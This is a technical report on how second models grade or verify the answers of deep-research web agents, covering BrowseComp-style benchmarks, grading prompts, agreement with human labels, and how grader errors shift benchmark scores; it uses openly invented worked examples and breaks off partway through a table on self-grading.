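# Using a second model to check or grade the answers of deep-research agents

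## Research agents, verifiers and graders

A research agent is a language model that searches the web and reads pages over many steps before it answers a question. Companies usually offer these agents under the name "deep research". Their answers are equally fluent whether right or wrong, so developers often use another model to judge them. This report calls that second model the later model because it works after the agent has finished, though it may have been released before the agent.

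A second model can act as a grader or a verifier. A grader decides whether the agent's answer matches the reference answer, which the question's writers recorded as correct. A verifier has no reference answer and must judge from evidence whether the agent's answer is right. Laboratories use graders to score agents on benchmarks and to reward them in training. They use verifiers to choose among several answers, or to have an agent keep working when its answer fails a check.

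### From the question to the answer

A user might ask a research agent which engineer designed a suspension bridge that opened in the 1930s, later taught at a technical college in Chile, published a collection of chess problems, and had a brother who rowed at the Olympics. In this invented example, the answer is a name, Harald Lunde, and no single web page mentions all four conditions.

The agent writes a short piece of reasoning, runs a search or opens a page, reads the result, and repeats the loop. Engineers call this pattern ReAct, from "reasoning and acting". The model page for *AREX-Turbo*, a research agent from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), describes the task as searching across sources, assembling candidate answers (answers proposed before the final one is chosen), verifying multiple constraints, and revising the plan when the evidence is incomplete.

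To find the engineer, the agent could sensibly start with the condition that leaves the fewest people. Many engineers worked on bridges, but complete lists of Olympic rowers exist, and few rowers had a brother who built bridges. Suppose the search leads to an obituary of Einar Vik that mentions a 1934 suspension bridge, a teaching post in Valparaíso and a brother in an Olympic crew. Vik meets three of the four conditions, so the agent checks the fourth, the chess problems, and finds a book by an "E. Vik". After a few more searches, it learns that the author was a schoolteacher with the same name. The agent drops Vik, goes back to the list of rowers and eventually reaches Lunde, who meets all four conditions. This whole attempt, including every search, is one run.

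A more careless run would have stopped at Vik. That answer would have looked good because it had three true facts with sources and a real book with the right name on the cover. Verifiers and graders exist largely to catch wrong answers that look this convincing.

Runs vary a great deal in length. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports how many searches different models made on the same hard questions. GPT-5 averaged about 22 or 23 per question and o3 about 24 to 26, depending on the search engine, while the weaker gpt-4.1 averaged about nine or ten. Newer set-ups allow much longer runs. In its July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens (words or fragments of words) as a baseline.

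The *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes runs of hundreds of steps in which the agent loses focus on the original question as its log of searches grows, and small early errors lead to larger ones. After reading two hundred pages about bridges, the agent can stop considering the chess problems. Many systems shorten the log by replacing older parts with a summary, which can omit useful details. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, notes that in long coding sessions each summary can leave out why an earlier fix failed. In a research run, a summary could similarly leave out why the agent dropped Vik.

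The agent also has to decide when to stop, without any sign from the web that its search is complete. In *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty as distinguishing something the agent has not found yet from something that does not exist. If the agent finds no chess book by Lunde, Lunde may not have written one, or the only record of it may be in an unscanned library catalogue. The agent can keep searching, guess, or return a refusal (a reply that gives no answer). A verifier that checks Lunde's name afterwards faces the same uncertainty.

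An agent's own estimate of how sure it is can be too unreliable to replace a second model. Chen and colleagues had each agent state its confidence as a percentage and measured the calibration error, which is roughly the gap between stated confidence and actual success. The error was about 9% for GPT-5 with the better of two search engines, but about 69% for gpt-4.1 with the worse one, which made that agent's stated confidence almost useless to a user.

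### Hard to find, easy to check

A question maker can write the Lunde question by starting from the man and adding facts about him until they fit nobody else. The agent has to start from the facts and find the man. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 400 engineers worked on suspension bridges in that decade. Testing each of them against the other three conditions could take 1,200 look-ups, whereas checking "Lunde" against all four takes four. Real agents search less blindly, and the saving that researchers have measured depends on the set-up, but question makers work this way because the task strains a strong agent while a person can confirm the answer in minutes.

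The imbalance helps verifiers only up to a point, because four successful look-ups can show that Lunde fits the question without showing that nobody else does. To rule out other people, a verifier has to rely on the maker's care or search for others who fit, which takes much of the effort that checking was meant to save.

Questions of this kind are open-ended only in the sense that the agent writes its answer as free text instead of choosing from a list. "Lunde", "H. Lunde" and a paragraph that ends in his name are all possible replies, but only one person is correct. Elsewhere, "open-ended" often also covers tasks such as writing a market report, where many different results would be acceptable. Grading such a report leaves far more room for subjective judgment than checking a single name. DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks of this broader kind, uses rubrics in which experts set out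 what a good report needs in accuracy, depth, presentation and citations. According to Anthropic, the DRACO paper found that changing the judge model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of the systems stays the same.

Gupta and colleagues call the single-answer format a deliberate and effective strategy because it made automatic grading cheap and objective. They object that it leaves out much real research, which requires a complete list, such as every clinical trial of a certain kind. An agent that excels at finding one obscure name may still miss half the list or count the same item twice, so their own benchmark of 900 tasks centres on lists. Their objection is fair, and it also applies to later models, since evidence that a model judges names and dates reliably doesn't show much about how it would judge a long report.

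### BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known set of single-answer questions for research agents. Agents search the live web for short answers to its 1,266 questions. This makes the test realistic but somewhat unstable, because pages vanish and search engines change, so two agents tested six months apart do not search the same web. Answers can also leak onto the web. Anthropic scanned its multi-agent BrowseComp runs afterwards for leaked answers and counted any run with a problem as incorrect.

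BrowseComp also omits the web pages that support its answers, so when an agent fails, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it searched badly or reasoned badly. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to fix this. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its reference answer and asked for pages that support every clue. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 produced no usable evidence and another 137 because at least one cited page would not download. Fourteen student annotators then marked the passages that justified each clue in the remaining 1,005 questions. They searched for at least 20 minutes themselves before giving up on a question. This took more than 400 hours and left 830 questions.

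The team added distractors to these by splitting each question into about seven simpler searches and collecting what a commercial search service returned. The final library is fixed and contains 100,195 documents. On average, each question has about six documents with supporting evidence and 76 misleading ones. Every agent searches the same library, and researchers can see whether an agent ever received the right document. In 2025, replacing an older keyword search engine with a newer one raised the share of questions GPT-5 answered correctly from 55.9% to 70.1%.

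The fixed library also has weaknesses. By default, the search tool returned only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 86.5% of the questions, at least one relevant document contained the answer within those tokens. For the rest, an agent could find every relevant document and still not see the answer. The annotators also started from the reference answer and looked for evidence to support it, which is a weaker test than looking for a rival answer, and they missed some errors in the answer key.

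On the original BrowseComp, top scores at the end of 2026 are in the low nineties. OpenAI's September table lists GPT-6 Astra at 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%, each at the effort setting where it scored highest. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3*, whose weights anyone can download, gives 91.2%. Anthropic reached 93.6% with a team of ten Opus 5 agents that exchanged messages as they worked, about three points above its best single agent. It used a pre-release configuration for that test and advises reading the scores as comparisons between set-ups rather than as absolute levels. Anthropic's November page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports the search ability of its newest flagship on a different test, WANDR, and the model has no BrowseComp score.

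The grader matters more now that scores are so close. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 differ by 0.7 points, or about nine questions out of 1,266. A grader that wrongly accepted ten answers from one model and none from the other could reverse their order.

### The same answer before a grader and a verifier

Suppose the agent answers "Einar Vik". A grader compares this with the reference answer, "Harald Lunde", and can reject it without any information about bridges or chess. A verifier is given only the question, the name and perhaps the agent's notes. To reject Vik, it has to find out that two men shared a name, which is roughly what the agent failed to do. A reply such as "H. A. Lunde, the Bergen bridge builder" is harder for the grader, which must decide whether the extra details describe the same man.

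The grader can be a weaker model than the agent because comparing an answer with a known one is much easier than doing the research. Chen and colleagues used gpt-4.1 to grade every agent, including the newer and much stronger GPT-5. When a person asks an agent a new question, there is no known answer to compare against, so only a verifier can help.

The literature uses "verifier" in several ways. Researchers who write about training often call both kinds of model "verifiers", and a "verifiable reward" commonly means one that depends on matching a reference answer. Anthropic uses "verifier" for the scan for leaked answers. An accuracy figure for a "verifier" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model was given the reference answer. An accuracy of 95% would be ordinary for a model that only has to compare two names, but remarkable for one that has to do its own research.

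### The four outcomes of a verdict

Whichever job it does, a later model accepts or rejects an answer that is in fact correct or wrong. That gives four outcomes.

| | The answer is correct | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The later model accepts it** | true positive | false positive |
| **The later model rejects it** | false negative | true negative |

Accepting Vik is a false positive. Rejecting Lunde, perhaps because the chess book never turned up, is a false negative.

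The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the later model accepts. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Each rate is calculated from one column of the table, so it doesn't depend on the number of answers in the other column. The base rate is the share of all judged answers that are in fact correct.

A user of the verdicts usually wants to know something else, namely how many of the accepted answers are wrong. That depends on all three quantities. With base rate $b$, false positive rate $f$ and false negative rate $n$,

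$$\text{share of accepted answers that are wrong} = \frac{(1-b)f}{(1-b)f + b(1-n)}.$$

A verifier with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 5% accepts 10% of wrong answers and 95% of correct ones. If it checks 1,000 answers and 900 are correct, it accepts 855 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so about 1% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If only 200 are correct, it accepts 190 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, and the share rises to about 30%. The verifier is the same in both cases, so the increase comes from a change in the agent or in the difficulty of the questions.

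The base rate also distorts the simplest measure of a later model, the percentage of verdicts it gets right. If 91.5% of the answers are correct, a program that accepted every answer would be right 91.5% of the time, even though its false positive rate would be 100%.

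## How a grader compares an answer with the reference

Grading is trivial when the agent's answer and the reference answer are both "Harald Lunde". In many replies, though, the agent uses another form of the name, mentions it somewhere in three pages of findings, or offers two names without choosing between them. Graders therefore follow a prompt, a fixed set of written instructions on how to treat such cases, and small differences in its wording can change the grade.

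Suppose a question describes Lunde without naming him, mentions that his bridge opened in the 1930s, and asks for the bridge's name and the length of its main span. The reference answer, also invented, is "Halsvik Bridge, 412 metres".

### The common prompt, step by step

Research teams often reuse one grading prompt almost word for word. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) takes it from the official BrowseComp evaluation code and applies it to questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) uses it for BrowseComp-Plus, and *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses it for a benchmark of 335 questions about very recent facts. The grader receives the question, the agent's response and the reference answer, and fills in five fields in a fixed order.

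The grader first copies out the agent's final answer, or writes "None" if the response has no exact final answer. This keeps it from giving credit for a name the agent only mentioned in passing. If the correct answer is Halsvik Bridge, for example, an agent might report that it considered Halsvik, ruled it out because the span seemed too short, and settled on Nordsund Bridge. The response contains the correct name, but the agent's answer is Nordsund. The "None" option keeps the grader from inventing an answer when the agent gave none. "None" normally leads to a verdict of "no", the same verdict a wrong answer gets, although refusing to answer is a different failure.

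Extraction is an imperfect safeguard because the grader already has the reference answer. Given a vague response, it may extract whichever phrase matches the reference. A team could avoid this by using one model call to extract the answer without the reference and another to compare the extracted answer with it, but grading each answer would then take two calls.

The reference answer appears directly below the extracted one. The grader then compares two short pieces of text, so the agent's confident tone or long list of sources should influence the verdict less.

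In the third field, the grader explains why the answer is right or wrong, considering only "meaningful differences" between it and the reference. It should ignore a missing capital letter or "m" in place of "metres". The explanation comes before the verdict so that it can influence the verdict. A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation written afterwards could only justify a decision already made.

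The prompt doesn't define "meaningful". The official BrowseComp-Plus version, which Kim and colleagues reprint, is more explicit. It allows variations in wording and allows the agent's answer to be more precise or wordier than the reference "as long as its additional details are correct". It also lacks the "None" instruction.

The grader's verdict is "yes" or "no". A number may differ from the reference by a small margin of error, but any other inconsistency or ambiguity means "no". There is no partial credit, so an answer that names the right bridge but gives the wrong length scores the same as one that names the wrong bridge. The benchmark score is the percentage of questions that received a "yes".

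The program that reads the grader's verdict sometimes can't parse it. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the program retries an unreadable verdict up to five times and then marks the answer incorrect, so a formatting error by the grader counts as a wrong answer by the agent. *LiveBrowseComp* also reports that the program treats an output beginning with "A" as correct and one beginning with "B" as incorrect. An output in the format specified in the grader's prompt would begin with neither letter, so the paper must have left out part of the procedure.

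The last field records the agent's stated confidence, not the grader's. Researchers need it to calculate calibration errors like those that Chen and colleagues measured. If the agent stated no confidence, the grader enters 100%. With this default, an agent that never states its confidence and answers 60% of questions correctly would appear overconfident by 40 points.

### The ban on solving the problem

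While explaining its decision, the grader must not comment on the background, try to solve the problem, or argue for any answer other than the reference. Otherwise, it might attempt the agent's task from memory. The grader usually has no search tool and is sometimes a weaker model than the agent's. If it wrongly remembered Lunde as the designer of Nordsund Bridge, it could reject the correct reply and accept a wrong one. The score would then partly measure whether the agent and the grader had the same beliefs.

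*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tests how well models follow the reference they are given. The researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and paired both versions with matching candidate answers. In the bridge question, the reference would become "Nordsund Bridge", and the grader should then accept "Nordsund Bridge". Reliability dropped sharply across a broad set of models because they relied on knowledge from their training and disregarded the reference. Common changes to the prompt did not fix the problem.

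*Task Matters* (2025) found the same tendency on a much smaller scale, using 50 examples annotated by people. In the examples where the model and the annotators disagreed, even GPT-4o, a strong model when it was released, leaned towards its own knowledge. The paper also warns, based on GPT-5.2's results, that stronger models may have more of this bias.

These experiments exaggerate the practical danger in one respect. The swapped references were deliberately false, so a model that ignored them was often right about the world. On a benchmark with sound references, a grader's own belief does harm only when it is wrong. Graders may have such beliefs even about obscure questions. *LiveBrowseComp* found that one model, MiniMax M2.5, could answer 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without any tools when it had four attempts at each.

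Some teams don't forbid the grader to solve the problem. In *ContextBudget*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) graded BrowseComp-Plus answers with a shortened prompt that omits this ban but keeps the extraction, the comparison and the permission for correct extra details. The omission may matter less than it seems, because prompt changes helped little in the swapped-reference tests. Even if a ban stops a grader from writing out its own solution, what the model learned in training can still affect the grade. The omission does make scores harder to compare, since Kim and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all report accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus but each used a different prompt.

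### Exact matches, model graders and second opinions

A program can grade some short answers without a model. Zhang and colleagues used one on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two older sets of Wikipedia-based questions. The program compares the extracted answer with a list of accepted answers and marks an exact match as correct. If the run produced an answer but it doesn't match, a model (gpt-5.6-luna) checks it. The model can accept a correct answer that is worded differently, such as "USA" where the list has "United States".

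Sending the model only the answers that fail an exact match saves money and gives exact matches the same verdict every time. It also keeps what the model learned in training from affecting the clearest cases. It does little to prevent false positives, however, because a wrong answer almost never matches an accepted one exactly. Nearly all wrong answers still go to the model, which can either keep the rejection or change it to an acceptance.

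Using a model as the sole grader is simpler and handles free-form answers better. Zhang and colleagues made a model their main grader on BrowseComp-Plus for that reason. Kim and colleagues used a model on every benchmark, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and argued that short reference answers leave little ambiguity. Two papers can therefore report accuracy on the same benchmark but grade the answers differently.

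Model-only grading is common well beyond these two papers. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, uses an "equality checker" model to grade 1,000 open answers in HLE-Diamond, a version of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). In *DAGent*, Liu, Sun and Tan (2026) used a model judge to score their research agent and to reward it during training. The drawback is that one model's quirks affect every score. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues ran both the agent and the grader on GPT-5.4 nano, with more reasoning effort for the agent. If that model wrongly treated Halsvik Bridge and Nordsund Bridge as two names for one structure, the agent could name the wrong bridge and the grader could accept it.

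A team could also send borderline cases to a second model, but it would first have to find them, because the common prompt has no "unsure" verdict. Disagreement between two graders is one possible signal, though it may be rare. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 disagreed on less than 1% of BrowseComp-Plus answers, or at most eight of 830. This signal would also miss answers that both graders misjudge.

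Another option is to check every rejected answer again. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) offers some support for this from ordinary factual questions. Across 624 answers, yes-or-no grading against references wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. For 26 answers that reference-based labels had marked incorrect but human annotators considered correct, models with only the references gave average scores of about 0.29 to 0.34, while models that also had retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

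A second model with access to facts could therefore recover many correct answers that were wrongly rejected. But it would be doing the same work as a verifier and would cost as much to run, and each time it rechecked a rejected answer, it might accept a wrong one. The gain would probably be smaller on BrowseComp-style questions, because their makers try to ensure that only one answer fits.

### Long reports

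A grader that requires a short answer can give low scores to commercial research agents, which are built to write reports. In *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) tested several systems on 60 BrowseComp questions. Responses had to contain an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, and GPT-4o assessed both the answer and the format. Anthropic's and Google's deep-research products each scored 0%, and the researchers noticed that both often wrote long reports instead of concise answers. Their own agent, ODR+, answered six of the 60 questions correctly. It ran on the much smaller GPT-4o-mini but almost always produced the required format.

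The best evidence that format mattered comes from a test on ODR+. The researchers had it answer 20 questions in free text instead of its usual structured output, without changing its search method. Correct answers fell from five to none. The sample is small, but the test isolates the effect of format much better than a comparison between different companies' products.

The paper doesn't say how many of the two commercial systems' reports contained the correct answer somewhere, so their scores of zero could reflect failed searches, correct answers buried in the reports, or both. BrowseComp was very hard for most agents in 2025. A system with a 2% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 60 wrong about 30% of the time ($0.98^{60} \approx 0.30$), even with perfect formatting.

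Many set-ups now have the agent mark its final answer. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the agent puts it between answer tags, and an agent that reaches 250 steps or 256,000 tokens is told to give its final answer immediately. Tags make the answer easier to find, but an agent can still put a whole report between them.

*Video-DeepResearch* (2026), a paper about agents that answer questions on videos using web searches, includes a grading prompt that takes the opposite approach to Allabadi and colleagues. The grader reads the entire report and looks for the correct answer anywhere in it, including in tables and in the middle of paragraphs, so the agent doesn't have to label a final answer. A report that gives "Halsvik Bridge, 412 metres" in a table on its third page could pass. The paper's main text describes a narrower procedure, in which the researchers extract the final prediction from the last step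 of the run and then grade it, so it is unclear how much the prompt's generous wording affected the published scores.

Requiring a strict format can cause false negatives. An agent may clearly name the right bridge in its last paragraph but receive no credit because it left out a heading. If the grader searches the whole report for the reference answer, it can produce false positives, especially when the report names several candidates. Suppose an agent narrows the field to ten equally likely suspension bridges, lists five of them, and concludes that any of the five might be the one. The list would contain the right bridge half the time, whereas a single guess would be right only one time in ten, but the user would still have five bridges to check.

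The *Video-DeepResearch* prompt does require the grader to check that the report is consistent with the correct answer. This check should catch a report that mentions Halsvik Bridge only to rule it out. It is less likely to catch one that keeps Halsvik Bridge on a shortlist, because such a report doesn't contradict the reference.

The common prompt can handle a long report without going to either extreme. If the report ends by naming one bridge, the grader can extract that name however many pages come before it. If it ends with a shortlist, there is no single answer to extract, so the verdict should be "no". This seems the fairest of the three treatments because it penalises an agent for failing to choose but not for writing at length. However, the grader must extract the agent's conclusion faithfully, which is harder with a report of several thousand words than with a single line.

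### One question, six replies

The table lists six replies to the bridge question and the verdict each should get under each of three prompts, going by the prompts' wording. In this invented case, Halsvik Bridge opened in 1934 as Crown Bridge.

| Agent's reply | Common prompt | BrowseComp-Plus prompt | "Anywhere in the report" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crown Bridge, 412 metres | yes | yes | yes |
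| Halsvik Bridge, 412 metres, opened in 1934 | yes | yes | yes |
| Halsvik Bridge, 412 metres, opened in 1937 | yes | no | yes |
| Halsvik Bridge, about 410 metres | yes | yes | unclear |
| Either Halsvik Bridge, 412 metres, or Nordsund Bridge, 388 metres | no | no | yes |
| A suspension bridge in western Norway, 412 metres | no | no | no |

"Crown Bridge" is correct, but a grader can accept it with confidence only if it has learned that this is the bridge's old name. Models learn the aliases of famous landmarks, but may not learn those of a minor Norwegian bridge. One grader might treat the identical span as enough evidence that both names refer to the same bridge, while another might reasonably decline to guess. The question's writers could prevent this disagreement by adding the old name to the reference answer.

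The two opening dates show a problem with the BrowseComp-Plus prompt. It requires extra details to be correct, so the grader should accept the reply with 1934 and reject the one with 1937. But the question gives only "the 1930s" and the reference has no date, so a grader without outside knowledge can't tell which date is right. The prompt also forbids the grader to solve the problem again. In practice, a grader might extract only the name and length and accept both replies, or it might rely on a vague memory of the date. The common prompt avoids most of this problem by focusing on the final answer, but it allows the reply with the false date to be accepted.

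A date of 1951 would be easier to catch because it contradicts the question. The BrowseComp-Plus prompt would then clearly require a "no". Under the common prompt, graders could still disagree, because the name and length match the reference but the reply as a whole contains an inconsistency.

The rounded length is about half a percent below the true one, which most graders would probably consider a small margin. "About 400 metres" would be 3% too low, and the prompt gives no figure for deciding whether that is too much. A fixed percentage wouldn't work for every kind of number, because 1937 differs from 1934 by less than 0.2% but is still the wrong year. The "anywhere" prompt has no rule for rounding, so its entry in the table is "unclear".

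Under the common prompt, the reply with two bridges should probably be graded "no" because it is ambiguous. A careless grader could still extract the first bridge, find that it matches the reference, and write "yes". The right grade is less clear if the agent writes "probably Halsvik Bridge, though Nordsund Bridge is possible", because the agent states a preference and a grader could fairly treat Halsvik Bridge as the final answer.

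The reply about western Norway is true but doesn't name the bridge. *LiveBrowseComp* describes a grader that rejects imprecise answers, and such a grader would reject this one. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues use after a failed exact match is more lenient and accepts "a different but correct level of specificity". A grader following it might accept the reply because the exact span identifies the bridge well enough. But their examples are an abbreviation for a country and a full name where the reference has only part of it, and both still identify the thing. The bridge question asks for a name, so "no" is the better verdict.

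## How often graders are right, and what changes with the grader model

Even with a clear prompt, a grader can return the wrong verdict. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking people to judge a sample of the same answers and comparing the two sets of labels. The published checks are few and mostly small. The rate at which people and the grader disagreed ranged from one answer in 200 to more than one in five. They generally agreed more often on short answers than on long ones.

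### Comparisons with human labels

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used gpt-5.4-mini to grade results on four search benchmarks in *FINEVERIFY*, a study of one way to choose among several candidate answers. They reviewed 200 random examples by hand and disagreed with the grader on one.

One error in 200 answers is a rate of 0.5%, but a sample of this size is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%. The rate of false positives, wrong answers graded as correct, is even less certain because only wrong answers can produce them. Average accuracy in the study ranged from 59% to 77%, so perhaps 60 of the 200 answers were wrong. A grader that accepts 5% of wrong answers would have about a one in twenty chance of rejecting all 60.

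Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, used GPT-5 to grade ordinary factual questions that models answered from memory. One annotator labelled a sample of 50 answers per model for each type of question, following the same guidelines as GPT-5. On questions with a single correct answer, the annotator and GPT-5 agreed 98.0% of the time. These answers were easy to grade because the researchers had told the models to reply in one short sentence with no introduction or explanation.

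Agreement was lower on a set of legal questions with longer answers. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions about South Korean fire-safety rules from a government petition site, with the National Fire Agency's official replies as reference answers. GPT-4o answered the questions and graded its own answers. Two of the researchers also rated the answers independently, with access to the official replies and relevant legal documents. The grader agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of the answers. This table shows the results as shares of all answers.

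| | People: correct | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **GPT-4o: wrong** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

False positives made up 0.9% of all answers. People judged 28.0% of the answers wrong, so the grader accepted about 3.2% of the wrong answers. It rejected 15.0% of the correct ones. GPT-4o marked 62.1% of its own answers correct, about ten points less than the 72.0% that people marked correct.

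Chae and colleagues traced most of the false negatives to short official replies. When GPT-4o's answer was more specific than the reply, the grader tended to penalize the extra detail. The false positives included generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the ministry responsible.

The prompt may have made the grader stricter. The grader had to reply with only 1 or 0, and could accept an answer only if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive". With the common BrowseComp prompt, the grader writes an explanation first and only checks whether the final answers match.

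The two human raters did not always agree either. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.88. With 72% of the answers correct, this means they disagreed on about 5%, a little under half as often as GPT-4o disagreed with the human labels.

Graders did much worse in an older study, *Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, May 2025). It compared three grader set-ups with human annotators, who labelled 330 answers about companies' climate reports as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gave the same label as the annotators on 50.0% of the answers without seeing the question and 54.2% when it saw the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also saw the question, matched them on 68.7%.

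If "incomplete" counts as wrong, Claude's labels matched the human ones on 78% of the answers. Claude accepted 18 of 156 wrong answers (a false positive rate of 11.5%) and rejected 54 of 174 correct ones (a false negative rate of 31.0%). Mankour and colleagues considered this strictness desirable because false positives would inflate scores. But a grader that rejects almost a third of correct answers can distort a ranking, since an agent whose phrasing suits the grader can score higher than an equally accurate one.

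In both studies of longer answers, the grader was far more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports the same imbalance. Most of these answers differ from the single names and dates required in search benchmarks, so the error rates may not apply to those benchmarks.

### What a correlation means for yes-or-no verdicts

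The largest of these comparisons on search agents reports correlations instead of percentages. For *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to create 400 English and 400 Chinese questions from recent web pages, then tested 12 models on them. Two experts separately labelled 800 randomly chosen answers, then discussed the cases where they differed. Nine graders judged the same answers, using a prompt that closely resembles the common one. Their Spearman correlations with the human labels ranged from 0.730 to 0.864.

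A Spearman correlation measures how similarly two lists rank the same items. Yes-or-no verdicts have only two ranks, so their Spearman correlation equals the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros. A value of 1 means the grader always agrees with people, and 0 means its verdicts are unrelated to theirs.

Suppose the grader and the people each label the same share $p$ of the answers correct, and disagree on a share $d$. Because their totals are equal, half the disagreements go each way, so both label $p - d/2$ of the answers correct. The covariance is then $p - d/2 - p^2$. Dividing it by the variance, $p(1-p)$, gives

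$$\text{correlation} = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}.$$

The term $2p(1-p)$ is how often two graders would disagree if each randomly labelled a share $p$ of the answers correct. When both graders label the same number of answers correct, Cohen's kappa has the same formula.

GLM-5-Chat had the highest correlation with the experts, 0.864. The 12 models' scores with search tools average about 27%. If the same share $p$ of the 800 answers was correct, then $2p(1-p)$ is about 0.39 and the disagreement rate $d$ is $0.136 \times 0.39$, or about 5.4%. GLM-5-Chat would then have disagreed with the experts on about 43 of the 800 answers, and Kimi-K2.6-Chat, the weakest grader, on about 85. If the sample also included runs without search tools, which mostly failed, $p$ would be closer to 16% and both estimates would fall by about a third.

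The formula is only approximate when one side is stricter than the other. For the legal questions, it gives 0.74 if $p$ is the average of the two totals, while the exact correlation is 0.76. By this measure, GPT-4o graded long legal answers slightly better than the weakest grader graded answers on EvoBrowseComp.

The same formula explains why high agreement can mean little when most answers are wrong. Suppose a grader agrees with people on 95% of answers. If half the answers are correct, the correlation is 0.90. If one in ten is correct, it is 0.72, and if only 3% are correct, it is 0.14. In that 3% case, a program that rejected every answer would agree with people 97% of the time.

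Most wrong answers are easy to reject because they look nothing like the reference, such as "Nordsund Bridge" for "Halsvik Bridge". When an agent fails most of the time, these easy cases make up most of the sample and obscure how well the grader handles difficult replies, such as those that give an old name or a rounded length.

### From grader errors to benchmark scores

A grader's two error rates determine how far a published score is from the truth. Let $a$ be the agent's true accuracy, $\rho^+$ the false positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false negative rate. The grader accepts a share $1-\rho^-$ of the correct answers and $\rho^+$ of the wrong ones, so

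$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-\rho^-) + (1-a)\rho^+.$$

The same grader's effect depends heavily on the agent. The table assumes a 2% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate, and its figures are shares of all answers.

| True accuracy | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 38.0% | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 0.2% | 85.7% |

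The weakest agent's observed score is more than 1.5 times its true accuracy, and about 40% of the answers the grader marked correct for it are wrong. For an agent with a true accuracy of 40%, the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The strongest agent's score is 4.3 points too low, almost entirely because the grader rejects correct answers. With these error rates, the observed score equals the true accuracy only when that accuracy is $\rho^+/(\rho^+ + \rho^-)$, or about 29%.

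A very low score limits how high the grader's false positive rate $\rho^+$ can be, because an agent that is always wrong should still score about $\rho^+$. Without search tools, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.0% on the English half of EvoBrowseComp, averaged over three runs of 400 questions. The grader, GLM-5-Chat, therefore accepted none of the 1,200 answers, which suggests a false positive rate below about 0.25% on answers of that kind. But many of them may have been refusals or wild guesses, and a wrong answer backed by an hour of research is probably harder to reject.

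If researchers know both error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

The denominator, $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, is the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. $J$ is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. When $J$ is 0, no formula can recover the accuracy from the grader's verdicts. $J$ also matters when laboratories use the verdicts as rewards in training.

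If a grader has the same error rates on two agents, the observed gap between them is $J$ times the true gap. For GPT-4o on the legal questions, $J$ is about 0.82. Chae and colleagues report that GPT-4o's graded score was 44.0% with documents from a search engine and 59.0% with the right documents. Correcting these scores with the rates from the human check raises them to about 50% and 68%, which widens the gap from 15 points to 18. This assumes that the grader had the same error rates in both conditions.

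Near the top of a leaderboard, small uncertainties in the grader's error rates can matter more than the gaps between models. GPT-6 Astra's BrowseComp score of 91.5% would correspond to a true accuracy of 96.2% if the grader had the error rates in the table. If the grader had the same false positive rate but never rejected a correct answer, the true accuracy would be 91.3%. This 4.9-point difference is seven times Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.

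A score of 91.5% on 1,266 questions means that the grader rejected only about 108 answers. People could read all of them and correct every false negative, then check a random sample of the accepted answers for false positives. A random sample of 200 from all the answers would include only about 17 rejected ones, too few to estimate reliably how often the grader rejects correct answers.

### When a model grades its own answers

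Teams often use the same model to run an agent and grade its answers. The model may favour its own work, or make the same mistake in grading that it made in research.

Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) tested in *HyperBrowseComp* whether the choice of grader changed their results. Their benchmark has 423 questions in 13 languages, and many of the answers depend on videos, scanned documents or maps. Each agent's own model graded its answers in a fresh context with the question, the complete response and the accepted reference answers, but not the search log.

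The researchers then had three fixed graders use the same prompt to regrade 3,384 saved answers from eight combinations of model and search tool. They left out a ninth combination, in which many runs had failed.

| Grader | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Agreement with self-grading | Changed to wrong | Changed to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own model | 723 | 21.37% | – | – | – |
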